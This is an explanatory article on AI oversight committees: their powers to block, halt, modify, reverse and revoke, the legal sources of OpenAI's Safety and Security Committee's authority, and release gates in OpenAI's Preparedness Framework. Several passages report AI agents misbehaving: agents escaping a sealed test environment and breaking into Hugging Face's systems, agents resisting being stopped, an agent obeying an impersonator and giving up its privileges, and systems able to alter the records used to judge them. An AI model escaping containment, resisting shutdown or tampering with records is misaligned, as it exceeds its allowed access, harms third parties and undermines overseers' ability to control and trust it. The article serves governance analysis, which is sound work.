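# How AI oversight committees block, halt, modify and reverse decisions

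## Oversight committees and the powers they hold

An AI oversight committee is a group with a standing mandate to review an organisation's artificial intelligence systems, or the decisions those systems make. Companies, hospitals and government agencies run such groups under many names, such as "ethics board" and "governance council". Some can only give advice, while others can keep a product from reaching the public, switch off a system in use, or overturn its decision about a particular person.

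The number of S&P 500 companies with a designated committee responsible for AI oversight more than tripled in 2025, according to an Ernst & Young analysis cited in TechTarget's trade-press guide *Does your organization need an AI ethics committee?* That figure includes committees regardless of their powers, which vary a great deal.

### Decisions about AI systems and decisions by AI systems

A decision about an AI system determines whether people may train it, release it or keep it running. For example, a bank's managers may agree to put a new chatbot on the bank's website. A decision by an AI system is one the system itself makes about a person, such as when the bank's lending software rejects a customer's loan application.

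A contested decision and a faulty model call for different remedies. Switching off lending software does not get a refused customer's application reconsidered. The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) also makes this distinction in *The Law of Stop*, where he says that people who contest a loan or a grade want a fresh decision, while halting the whole model makes sense when it errs systematically. Individual appeals can still reveal a wider problem. If an appeal body keeps overturning the same kind of refusal, its files are evidence that something is wrong with the software itself.

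### The five powers

News reports and company charters use "stop", "pause" and "veto" loosely. Five terms cover what a committee can do:

- To block is to refuse or delay permission before a system is trained further, released or put to use.
- To halt is to stop a system, or part of its activity, that is already running.
- To modify is to let a system go ahead or continue only on changed terms, such as fewer users, fewer functions or added safeguards.
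- To reverse is to set aside a decision already made and restore, as far as possible, the position before it.
- To revoke is to withdraw an approval, permission or delegated authority granted earlier.

Everyday usage often departs from these definitions. For instance, The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* describes a panel at OpenAI with authority to "halt" the release of unsafe systems. Because those systems are not yet in public use, this is a power to block.

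An invented case shows when a committee can use each power during the life of a system. A hospital's cardiology department asks the hospital's AI committee to approve the purchase of software that reads referral letters from family doctors and sorts patients into urgent and routine queues. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of another specialty, recommends that governance begin before purchase and continue until decommissioning. For high-risk uses, it calls for tests on representative local data and a rollback plan, which is a prepared way to return to the earlier method of working. The cardiology department has only the vendor's test results, so the committee blocks the purchase until the department has tried the software on its own letters.

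If the committee had failed to meet, the hospital would have needed a default rule, which sets what happens when a committee does not decide. The rule could either let the purchase go ahead or make it wait.

In local tests, the software works well for most adults but badly for patients born with heart defects. The committee now modifies the proposal, approving the software only for adults without such defects and only if a nurse checks every letter the software marks as routine. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a framework for hospitals, lists what an oversight body should approve at this point, including the eligible population, the prohibited uses, a named clinical owner and the measures staff will use to monitor performance.

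Eight months later, the nurses report that the software has been sending patients with chest pain to the routine queue. Their report is the trigger, the evidence or event that permits or obliges a committee to act. The committee halts the software, and staff go back to sorting letters by hand. This protects later patients, but forty people are already waiting in the wrong queue. The committee reverses the software's decisions by moving them to the places they would have held in the urgent queue, though it cannot recover the weeks they have lost.

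The vendor then offers a new version. The committee had approved the old one, and according to the cardiovascular framework, a version change may invalidate the assumptions behind an earlier approval. The new version fails the hospital's tests. The halt on the software would have ended once the department met the restart condition (what it had to show before running the system again). Instead, the committee revokes its approval, and the hospital retires the software.

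### The kinds of body

A board committee consists of company directors. The best-known example in AI is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business. The Foundation says the SSC governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. Few AI developers have an equivalent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated the published safety policies of 12 companies and found board-level risk committee oversight at only three. It counted Anthropic among the three, although Anthropic had no designated risk committee.

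An internal review group consists of employees. At OpenAI, this group is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which assesses risks and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's judgments about whether a model's protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. The word "may" leaves open which judgments reach either group.

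The hospitals and agencies that have AI boards mostly use AI systems rather than build them. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a systematic review, recommends that a hospital's committee include data scientists, developers, clinicians, specialists in ethics and law, and patients.

An appeal board independent of the organisation re-examines its individual decisions. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputed content on Facebook and Instagram, is the usual example.

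A public authority, such as a regulator or a ministry, acts on organisations from outside and gets its powers from law. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists regulatory interventions that include ordering a company to retrain or re-certify a system and withdrawing approval. The first is a power to modify, and the second is a power to revoke.

Some organisations have no separate oversight body. The software company Zapier told TechTarget that it had spread the work across its leadership, IT, legal and talent development teams. As with a committee, whether this is enough depends on whether anyone on those teams can refuse.

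### Advisory and binding power

An advisory body makes recommendations for someone else to decide on, while a body with binding power makes rulings that the organisation must follow. California's safety standard for oil refineries, revised after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, includes both powers. Perez recounts that any employee may recommend shutting down a unit because of a safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order the shutdown. Even if the employee sees the danger first and is right about it, the unit keeps running until the operator agrees.

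Most company AI boards have been advisory. *How to design an AI ethics board*, an April 2023 paper by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, described Microsoft's internal AI ethics committee, AETHER, as advising the company's leadership. The only ethics board the three knew of that could make binding decisions was Meta's Oversight Board. Other companies have since claimed greater powers for their committees. The accounting software firm BlackLine told TechTarget that its AI governance committee has the final say on ethical and risk-related issues and can delay deployments, halt them or require changes.

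That claim comes from the company itself, and an internal board's "final say" is weaker than an external board's. Schuett and colleagues consider it very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. They also note that senior management or the directors can disband such a board when they choose. An external board can sign a legally enforceable contract with the company, but it still cannot force the company to obey, because the worst legal consequence the company faces is liability for breach of contract.

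A committee's powers can also shift from advisory towards binding. OpenAI set up the SSC in May 2024 to make recommendations to its full board, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member (OpenAI, 2024). That September the company announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee of the board. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair and Altman left. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* reported that the committee's responsibilities now extended beyond recommendations. In November 2025 The Independent quoted Kolter as saying that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". A request can normally be refused, and whether OpenAI could refuse this one depends on the committee's legal basis.

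Advice without legal force can still have effects. A board can publish its opinion, and its members can threaten to leave. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. The resignations drew public attention to the plan but effectively ended the board.

Zahra Timsah, who runs the AI governance company I-Gentic AI, told TechTarget, "If an AI committee can't influence or stop deployment, it's ethics theater." She sells governance products, so she has a financial interest in the question. An advisory committee would still pass her test if it influenced a deployment without being able to stop it.

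### Why a button is not yet a power

Laws and policy debates often treat stopping an AI system as a matter of fitting it with an off switch. Perez argues that the switch is only one part of an institutional arrangement, and he puts four questions to any stop:

- What can people technically stop, at what point, how quickly, and with what harm from the stop itself?
- Who has the authority to stop it, and against whose objection?
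- What evidence is enough to justify stopping?
- Whose knowledge counts in raising the alarm, confirming it or disputing it?

The answers are very easy for an escalator. Anyone present may press the red button, which stops the steps at once and usually without danger. The evidence for pressing it is a person visibly in trouble, and recognising that takes no expertise.

A stop button that people are free to press may still go unpressed. Early on 27 February 2026, at Davis station near Boston, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked button until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. In July the same escalator trapped a second person,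 and the escalator was stopped within about two minutes. Two incidents are too few to prove that the campaign made the difference.

Making the button more prominent also creates a risk. Washington's transit authority once left its escalator stop buttons unpublicised because officials feared that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Someone has to weigh the danger of needless stops against the danger that people won't know about the button in an emergency, and a better button design can't settle that question.

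An AI agent, a system that takes actions through software tools, makes all four questions harder. For example, a company's purchasing agent that emails suppliers, places orders and pays invoices might start ordering the wrong goods.

Perez identifies at least six places where people can interrupt an agent: the AI model, the connections to its tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips beneath them and the power supply. Ordinary measures work at each. For example, the company can cancel the agent's password for the payment system, which prevents the model from paying anyone through that account, whatever text it produces. But the program may try another route. Stopping the model does not cancel instructions it has already issued, and no interruption at any of the six places recalls an email or payment that has already been sent. Perez adds that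 a capable agent may resist being stopped. Researchers have produced such behaviour in controlled tests, which show that it can happen but not how often it does.

Authority over the agent is just as scattered. The model's developer, the company using the agent and the firm running the servers can each stop part of it, but none of them can stop all of it, and nobody has the legal authority to order a complete stop. Whoever gives the order must also be able to prove who they are. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's.

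Evidence that an AI system should be stopped may be hard to find. For example, each order placed by an AI purchasing agent might look reasonable on its own, with the error visible only across a hundred of them. Under most existing rules, the company operating a system decides for itself whether the threshold for stopping it has been reached, and the company may be relying on records that the system can alter.

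The party that detects a harm may also not control the system causing it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their sealed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI, which controlled the agents, did not trace the intrusion to them until four days later.

Perez devised his questions for stopping a system, but they also apply to a committee's other powers. Authority, evidence and knowledge matter as much when a committee refuses or withdraws permission. The technical side changes most. Blocking the purchasing agent before its first day takes little more than withholding its passwords, whereas reversing a morning of its orders means persuading dozens of suppliers, over whom no committee at the company has authority, to cancel contracts and return money.

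## Where binding authority comes from

Documents outside the committee determine whether OpenAI could turn down the SSC's request for a delay. A committee's refusal binds an organisation when someone can enforce it and the people who dislike it cannot simply rewrite the rule behind it.

If a chief executive creates a committee by email, nobody can sue to enforce the email, and the chief executive can abolish the committee by sending another. Firmer sources of authority differ in who can enforce them and who can amend them.

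| Source of authority | Who can enforce it | Who can amend it |
|---|---|---|
| Charter (the founding document a company files with the state) or bylaws (its internal rules) | Directors and shareholders | The board, usually with a shareholder vote for the charter |
| Contract | Whoever signed it, by suing | The same parties, by agreement |
| Share rights, such as a right to choose directors | The shareholder who holds them | The company, usually with that shareholder's consent |
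| Agreement with a regulator | The regulator, usually in court | The regulator and the organisation together |
| Statute | The authority it names, and sometimes private individuals | The legislature |

The SSC began with less than any of these, a resolution of OpenAI's own board. It gained firmer support in October 2025.

### The board's resolution of 2024

On 16 September 2024 OpenAI announced that the SSC would oversee model launches "along with the full board", with "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". The announcement left unclear whether the SSC could delay a release that the rest of the board wanted to go ahead with.

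The SSC's binding authority may come from a unanimous written consent, a resolution that every director signs without holding a meeting. OpenAI's directors signed one defining the SSC's role on 15 September 2024, the day before the announcement, but the company has not published it. Whatever its terms, the directors who pass a resolution can normally repeal it. The SSC of 2024 could therefore bind OpenAI's managers only as long as the board continued to support it.

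### The agreements with California and Delaware

Two state attorneys general gained a say over the committee because OpenAI began as a charity. In 2024 the company planned a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit parent's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets held in that state. Jennings opened a review in October 2024, and she and Bonta pressed OpenAI to change the plan.

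Under the version completed on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, a new for-profit public benefit corporation. This type of company has a stated public purpose as well as duties to shareholders. The two officials could use charity law to bargain over OpenAI's safety committee only because OpenAI started as a nonprofit.

Bonta's agreement with the Foundation is a memorandum of understanding (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). Paragraph 11 lets the SSC demand mitigation measures, which are steps to reduce a risk, and the strongest of these is to stop a model or other AI system from being released. The SSC has this authority even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", so on this wording Kolter's committee could hold back a model that had passed every test in OpenAI's safety policy.

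Jennings obtained the same power for the SSC as a condition of not objecting, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

In paragraph 9 of the California memorandum, OpenAI also promises a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group that is to give the SSC "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization". With an approval right, OpenAI Group cannot release a model until the committee approves it, whereas a power to require measures holds up a release only if the committee uses it. The word "effective" could cover an arrangement that works like an approval right without formally being one, and the "current practice" rests at least partly on the unpublished consent.

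The parties to the memorandum are the attorney general and the Foundation. Either can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, so a judge would have to decide what to order. OpenAI Group is not a party, so the attorney general's most direct route under the agreement is to make the Foundation use its control over the company.

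The SSC's powers have weaker protection against amendment than the agreement as a whole. OpenAI promises in paragraph 11 that the committee "will continue to have" its authority, but the next sentence provides for "advance notice to the Attorney General of any material changes" to that authority. The memorandum does not expressly require Bonta's consent to such changes. Notice gives him time to object, and he could argue in court that a change breaks the promise.

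The notice period is 21 days for some larger changes, including a change of control of OpenAI Group, a new mission, or an amendment that removes the Foundation's right to appoint directors. If the Foundation leaves out required information, the notice does not count as filed. Bonta may also hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) reads the attorneys general's powers more broadly. The campaign, run by legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee who opposed the original plan, argues that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the SSC allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons, because the Foundation's directors would then have failed in their duty to its mission. The attorneys general could therefore act against a committee that is too lenient as well as a company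 that disobeys it, but they would have to prove why the directors acted as they did.

### Choosing and removing the company's directors

If OpenAI Group defied the SSC, the Foundation could sue under the contract or replace OpenAI Group's directors. The Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N common stock, which gives its board "sole power and authority" to appoint those directors. The Foundation's board can also remove them, and can replace them "at any time", according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

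Using this power to enforce a delay would take several steps. If the SSC required a delay and OpenAI Group's management refused, the Foundation's board would have to vote to remove the company directors who supported management and appoint others. The new directors would then order the chief executive to comply, or dismiss him. A determined management could release the model before the last step, so the power works better as a threat than as a way to stop an imminent release. The threat is weaker because nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

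Shareholders other than the Foundation have limited power to remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation lets a two-thirds shareholder vote remove a director, but these shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and current and former employees and investors the other 47%. If each share carries one vote, the other shareholders would need about nine-tenths of the votes outside the Foundation to reach two-thirds, so they could not do it without Microsoft.

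Even if shareholders voted to remove a director, the Foundation would choose the replacement. Not For Private Gain still objects to the arrangement, because shareholders could use it against directors who seem too devoted to the mission. Issuing new shares would reduce the Foundation's ownership percentage and make a removal vote easier to win.

The Foundation has some protection against losing its special shares. OpenAI Group needs its written approval to issue more Class N stock and, with some exceptions, to create other shares that can vote on directors. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up its Class N stock. OpenAI is reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain (2026) asks the company to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights will survive the sale.

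### The duty to consider only the mission

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance its public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. On safety and security, however, the memorandum requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The SSC's members have the same duty when they act for the committee.

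Suppose a new model performs well but gives worrying help with one kind of cyberattack. Fixing it would take three months and cost OpenAI Group $2 billion in sales. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the lost sales against the danger, but OpenAI Group's directors are not allowed to, even if the delay would hurt the share price.

The rule is in the public-benefit article of the company's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI Group cannot amend any part of that article without the Foundation's written approval, so its directors cannot remove the duty by their own vote.

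Even with money excluded from the decision, a director may approve an early release that they sincerely believe serves OpenAI's mission. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which the company's charter describes as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that OpenAI has argued in the past that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe. A director who privately wanted the sales could make the same argument. Not For Private Gain therefore wants the attorneys general to insist on records, written at the time, of how the SSC reached its important decisions.

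The Foundation also has a financial interest. Its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at closing, and it holds a warrant (a right to acquire more shares) that pays out if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed and could bias the SSC. The mission-only duty is meant to exclude this kind of motive, but it cannot stop directors from knowing what a delay would cost the Foundation.

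### What OpenAI has not published

The scope of both the duty and the approval right depends on the phrase "safety and security", and OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. The memorandum partially defines safety and security issues as including "all actions and decisions" that SSC members take in that role, while the SSC's approval right covers company actions "relating to safety and security". Because each depends on the other, a disagreement about whether a matter belongs to the SSC would have to be settled from other documents.

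OpenAI's February 2026 contract with the Pentagon could cause such a disagreement. Company managers could treat it as a sale, while SSC members could see it as a decision about how dangerous capabilities will be used. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the SSC reviewed the contract. The campaigners also regret that the mission-only duty does not expressly cover lobbying, where the company's commercial interests could conflict with its mission.

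The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal evaluation, so the SSC had no release to halt. Its mandate covers "model development and deployment", and its authority to require mitigation measures may well extend to safer test environments. It is less clear whether the SSC could order OpenAI to stop a training run, because the only stopping power specified in the memorandum applies to releases.

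The contract and the 2024 consent probably contain many of the answers. OpenAI promised to send Attorney General Bonta the contract and any material amendments, so his office should know more than the public does. In its September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "presumed compliant" on the approval right because OpenAI had not disclosed whether the right was still in place.

OpenAI's staff may not have clear instructions either. The Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding when a model is safe enough to release, dated from April 2025 and had not been updated to reflect the restructuring when Not For Private Gain reviewed it. It did not mention the SSC's power under the October agreements to require mitigation measures. An employee who read only the framework would not learn that the committee could still refuse a model that met the policy's thresholds.

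### What statutes add

A statute binds a company even if the company has made no promises. Under California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, large developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking their own published safety frameworks. If a company's framework required a committee's approval before releasing a model, releasing one without that approval could violate state law.

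The company still writes the framework. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework and notes, for example, that it omits the SAG's responsibility for judging whether safeguards are sufficient. If that reading is right, OpenAI could overrule the SAG in violation of the Preparedness Framework without being penalized for violating the newer framework.

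Bonta can also use laws that apply to businesses generally. On 16 November 2026 he sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group over the Hugging Face attack. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office) cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he alleges, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

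A court has yet to rule on those allegations. If Bonta won, a court order could bind OpenAI regardless of the SSC's view. The Foundation, whose committee is supposed to restrain OpenAI, is also a defendant.

### Anthropic's trust and the White House accord

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust acts by choosing directors. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Anthropic, 2023) describes a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and the number it can elect was to grow to a majority of the board.

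The shares resemble the OpenAI Foundation's Class N stock, but the 2023 design has no equivalent of the SSC's power over releases. If the trustees thought Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could replace directors they had the right to remove, but the board would still make the decision about the model.

Anthropic's shareholders can also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees, so the trust's independence from investors depends partly on the investors themselves. OpenAI Group, by contrast, needs the Foundation's written approval for charter changes that would single out and harm the Foundation's rights as Class N holder.

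The White House accord of September 2026 offers less legal support than either arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Donald Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". A company that set up a powerless committee would risk political pressure, but nobody could sue it for breaking the accord. A company could give its committee firmer authority by writing the committee's powers into the company charter or a contract with an outside body.

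OpenAI has begun to act on the commitment to outside scrutiny. In November 2026 it named four independent evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and linked their work to the accord. They can receive unreleased models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. With this access, the evaluators may find a danger the company has missed, but access alone does not let them block a release.

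### Choices in designing a board

Schuett and colleagues' paper on AI ethics boards treats legal form, membership, decision-making and resources as separate design choices. A board can therefore have strong formal powers but be unable to use them well. Applying these categories to the SSC shows which choices OpenAI has made public.

The SSC's legal form is unusual because it belongs to the Foundation, a separate legal entity that can sign a contract with OpenAI Group and enforce it. A committee of OpenAI Group's own board would normally have no separate legal existence, so any such contract would in effect be the company's promise to itself.

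The memorandum requires the SSC's chair to sit on the Foundation's board and stay off the company's. It sets no such rule for the other members. In September 2024 these were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2026) announced that he was joining the committee too, which adds technical expertise. He also criticised the AI industry, including OpenAI, writing that it was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

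The memorandum specifies no quorum, voting threshold or deadline for the SSC's decisions, and these details can determine the outcome. For example, if a committee of four split evenly over a release, the tie would normally block the release if it required the committee's approval, but would let it go ahead if the committee had to vote for a delay.

The Foundation has a stronger claim to resources than many oversight bodies. OpenAI Group must supply the staff, technology and services that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, and OpenAI Group cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent. The arrangement does not establish how much of this support reaches the SSC.

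The SSC's chair may attend all of OpenAI Group's board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get on AI safety and security. These rights cover only what the board itself learns, so if managers kept a failed safety test from the board, this clause would not entitle the chair to hear of it.

The case for giving such a body a veto rests largely on incentives. A developer earns money from a release, while much of the harm from a dangerous model may fall on people outside the company. Unlike advice, a veto takes the final decision away from the developer. Sahoo and co-authors (2026) argue for an institutional veto, but their model assumes that every veto is fully enforced, so it cannot prove that vetoes hold in practice. If OpenAI Group ignored the SSC, for example, the Foundation's directors would have to sue the company or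 remove its directors, and most of the Foundation's directors would be acting against a board they also sit on.

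## Blocking a release before it happens

A release gate is a point in development that an AI model may not pass until named people have reviewed the model. Blocking a model there is simpler than withdrawing it later, because no customer depends on it yet. Other AI developers have gates too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that recur in developers' published policies, including tests before deployment and commitments to stop development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready.

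OpenAI has published much of its review procedure, and the SSC's chair has testified about using it. In its November 2026 account, OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages. During research, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. During external deployment, it is available to customers. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage, and the reviewers examine both the model and its safeguards.

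The reviews between stages matter because a review just before public launch comes too late for some dangers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had not reached any customer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes an even earlier check, requiring structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants, but OpenAI calls that standard aspirational.

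### What staff submit

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the most detailed description of the gate. The procedure applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and to agents used only inside the company if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones. It also applies to some changes to existing models, such as publishing a model's weights (the numerical values that determine how it behaves). In doubtful cases, the SAG decides whether the procedure applies.

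Staff run automated tests for three kinds of dangerous capability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. They test a version that almost never refuses requests, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model. They still treat the results as a minimum, since better tools may later draw more out of the same model. The results go to the SAG in a Capabilities Report.

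A model with a dangerous capability also needs a Safeguards Report. The report describes the ways the model could cause severe harm in the proposed release, identifies a safeguard against each, gives evidence of how well the safeguard works and assesses the remaining risk. For a model that can write cyberattacks, staff might claim that it refuses harmful requests, that monitors catch users who get around the refusals, or that only trusted customers have access. They have to explain how they measured the effectiveness of each safeguard.

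It is less clear who now does this work. In December 2023 Aleksander Madry, the head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, said his team would send the SAG a monthly report, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases*. OpenAI dissolved the team in August 2026 and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents. The change need not make the assessments worse, but it could if the new assessors also had launch dates to meet.

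### The threshold

The framework has two thresholds for each kind of capability. A model reaches High if it could significantly increase an existing danger, and Critical if it could create a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

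OpenAI may release a High model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development. Staff decide in advance which test scores suggest that a model has crossed a threshold, but the SAG also considers other evidence, including whether the tests were sound.

An earlier rule was easier to check. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, published in February 2025, explains that the company could then deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after safety measures. Scoring a model took judgment, but anyone who knew the score could tell whether the model passed. The "sufficiently minimize" standard has no such limit, so two careful reviewers could read the same Safeguards Report and disagree about whether the model passes.

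OpenAI's policies also differ on how severe a harm must be to count. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for Californian and European law, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The risk that a model might help someone kill 200 people would therefore count under the Frontier Governance Framework, but the harm would not be severe under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has other safeguards for harms below the Preparedness Framework's threshold.

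OpenAI also allows itself to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The framework contained no standard for the safeguards a Critical model would need, and it required OpenAI to halt further development until one existed. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra had become the first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, and a limited release followed. OpenAI had promised in August to revise the framework but had not yet done so, so a reviewer of Astra had no published Critical standard to apply. Not For Private Gain describes the company's protections for the model as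 improvised.

### From staff to the board committee

Four groups have a part in OpenAI's decision:

| Group | What it works from | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Tests of the model and its safeguards | Write the two reports |
| SAG | The reports, and outside experts if it wants them | Recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or different release conditions |
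| Leadership | The SAG's recommendation | Approve or reject it |
| SSC | Briefings from leadership, and any further information it requests | Delay a release or require safety measures |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) cannot block a model, because it makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Its members are also instructed to keep any further steps "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. This instruction favours adding a safeguard over refusing a release.

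The SSC can block a release, a power backed by the agreements with the two attorneys general, but it needs to understand the model to use that power well. Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions* reported in 2024 that OpenAI's leaders would have to brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major releases, as they had for o1-preview. The committee therefore learns about a model largely from the people whose decision it is checking. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone specifically to help them oversee the company.

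Because leadership decides first, the SSC's power to block a release matters when leadership wants to go ahead, or when leadership drops a plan because it expects the committee to object. The second kind of influence would be hard to see from outside.

Under the 2025 framework, the SAG receives a Capabilities Report for every covered model, whereas in the November 2026 account, review by the SAG and SSC only "may" happen. Perhaps every public release still gets the full review and "may" refers to decisions at earlier stages, but this is not stated in the account. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is similarly loose. OpenAI must write down why a model's risks are acceptable, drawing on recommendations from the SAG and outside experts "as available and appropriate".

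### If nobody decides

If the SAG has not finished reviewing a High model's Safeguards Report by the planned launch date, the framework's default is to wait. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, so an unfinished review does not count as approval. This promise applies only if someone has already found that the model is High.

Engineers can build the same rule into software. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes Control Room, a system that OpenAI introduced in November 2026 to supervise its research computing. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must link to an approved safety case. If Control Room stops working, researchers get no output from their models until it returns, which engineers call failing closed.

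A company could adopt an equivalent rule that no model goes out without its committee's recorded approval. If a release instead goes ahead unless the committee objects in time, managers who expect an objection have a reason to send the papers late.

### Records and second attempts

The framework requires OpenAI to document the reports the SAG receives, its decision and its reasoning. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, although OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive information. For major deployments, the company also promises to publish what it tested and why it decided to deploy. This promise does not require OpenAI to explain publicly why it held a model back.

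Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the written justification for a release must include foreseeable conditions that might invalidate it. For example, OpenAI might consider a model safe partly because customers cannot retrain it. If the company later offered retraining, staff would know that the justification no longer held. Under the Preparedness Framework, enabling retraining can also send an approved model through the approval process again.

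A record of a refusal can likewise state what would change the decision. The SAG's possible responses already suggest some options. Staff can run the tests it asks for, strengthen the safeguards or propose a narrower release. Without a written reason, they have to guess which of these would help, and a later reviewer cannot tell whether they fixed the original problem.

### How often the SSC has delayed a model

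The best public evidence comes from the 2026 trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. Zico Kolter testified that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee also asked for information or more data before its final review on many other occasions, and that these requests delayed models too. He added that the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, notes that the public still lacks details about when and why the committee acted.

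The delays caused by questions may be more informative than the two formal ones. A request for data delays a release only if the company waits for the answer, so OpenAI seems to have treated the SSC's final review as required before launch, at least on those occasions. This fits the "effective approval right" that the memorandum with California describes as current practice, though it does not prove that OpenAI had to wait.

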